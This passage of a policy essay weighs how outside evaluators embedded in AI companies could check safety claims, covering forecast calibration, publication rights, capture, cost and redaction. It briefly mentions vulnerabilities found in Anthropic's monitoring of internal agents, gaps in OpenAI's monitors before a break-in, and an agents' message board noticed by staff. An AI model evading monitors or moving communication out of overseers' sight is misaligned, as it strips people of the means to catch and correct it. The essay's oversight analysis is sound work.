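Researchers compared hundreds of CPI-based forecasts with final costs, which is how officials know that the forecasts are usually too low. The comparison was possible only because the Pentagon had kept the old forecasts. GAO can likewise compare the expected timelines of programs still under way with the 11 years that 43 major programs took, on average, to deliver a first capability.

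Nobody can check an AI company's estimate of catastrophic risk this way before it is too late. But such estimates rest on smaller predictions that a company could record and test. It might predict how often its monitor will catch planted misbehavior, or how long its safeguards will hold out against skilled attackers.

Suppose a company states before each of ten releases that there is a 90 percent chance that the new model's safeguards will withstand outside testers for a month. If its estimates are accurate, the testers should succeed about once. If they succeed four times, the company was either overconfident or very unlucky, since with accurate estimates four or more successes would occur in only about one in 80 such series. Readers could then discount its next estimate, including the parts they can't check.

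If people expect their predictions to be compared with the results, some will predict only what is nearly certain, so an outsider should help choose the questions.

### Embedded assessors inside AI companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with staff-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic announced such an arrangement in October 2026, and OpenAI followed in November. Both arrangements go well beyond earlier practice.

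OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented outside assessments as a way to validate the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. But when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account.

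METR already had deeper access for some other work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. That is good evidence that reviewers with access find problems the company has missed.

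The table compares METR's June evaluation with the new arrangements described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
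| Access | Two versions of the model, its written reasoning and answers to questions | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | Only with OpenAI's approval | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Through the approval process | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Power to stop a release | None known | None known | None known |

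Anthropic's terms look stronger on access and publication, but they apply only to METR. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI uses four organizations, which makes it less likely that all of them will miss the same problem. But an agreed scope can leave out something that turns out to matter, as the coverage of OpenAI's monitors did before the Hugging Face break-in. A delay can also matter a great deal when companies release new models every few weeks, because a warning that appears after a release can't inform the decision to release the model.

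It is less clear who pays for the assessors' time. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models. Refusing payment removes one kind of pressure, but an organization that depends on access still has a reason to keep those companies happy. The safest arrangement would be a common fund that every large developer contributes to, with someone other than the developers deciding which assessors go to which developer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning implies that assessors should also have fixed salaries, because a bonus for each problem found would encourage them to report many small problems, and a bonus for each report finished on time would encourage them to rush.

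Assessors with no power over model releases depend on the company, its directors or the public to act on what they find. The government inspectors at Lockheed's F-35 plant were effectively embedded assessors, and their accurate warnings went into reports marked not for public release.

A company would try much harder to influence an assessor who had a full veto, since that assessor could block a product worth billions. A better rule might be that a written objection automatically delays the release by two weeks and goes to the directors and the regulator. The company could still release the product afterward, but the objection would be on record.

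#### Capture

The most serious objection is that the assessors will come to see things as the company does. They eat lunch with its staff, admire its work and may hope to be hired by it. The company chose them and can presumably send them away. Anthropic compares its assessors to resident bank examiners, the government staff who work inside large banks, but the comparison is only partly reassuring. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks, even though the banks could not dismiss them.

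Distance also has drawbacks, because an evaluator who never visits is easier to mislead and learns only what the company sends. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia that found inspectors rarely completed a visit without a useful tip from staff. An assessor in OpenAI's offices in late May 2026 might have heard about the agents' message board from the team that had noticed it.

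A company can reduce the danger of capture by rotating assessors, appointing them for fixed terms that it can't cut short, and barring them from joining its staff for a year or two afterward. Having more than one organization assess each company would also help. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its mistakes, or its fear of losing access, could affect what the public learns about both.

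#### Cost

For the largest developers, a shortage of skilled people is a bigger obstacle to assessment than money. Even if each of Anthropic's six assessors cost $1 million a year, the total would be $6 million, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. But few people understand these systems well enough to question the engineers who build them, and answering those questions takes engineers away from other work, possibly safety work.

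Random checks would also help. An assessor could pick a few claims from each system card and trace them back to the transcripts, instead of repeating every test. Smaller developers, who can't host a permanent team, could share a team that visits unannounced.

#### Confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A detailed account of a weakness in a model's biology safeguards could help someone exploit it, and giving more people access raises the risk of leaked trade secrets and stolen passwords. But a company can also use confidentiality to hide embarrassing information, and readers can't judge whether a redaction is justified if they don't know it was made.

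METR discloses enough about its work that readers don't have to trust a company's judgment of what they need to know, though they still have to trust METR. Its Frontier Risk Report states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR (2026) also published the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's risk report, with an appendix on the differences between them.

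An embedded assessor should also be free to state that a redaction hid something important, and the company should have no power to remove that statement.
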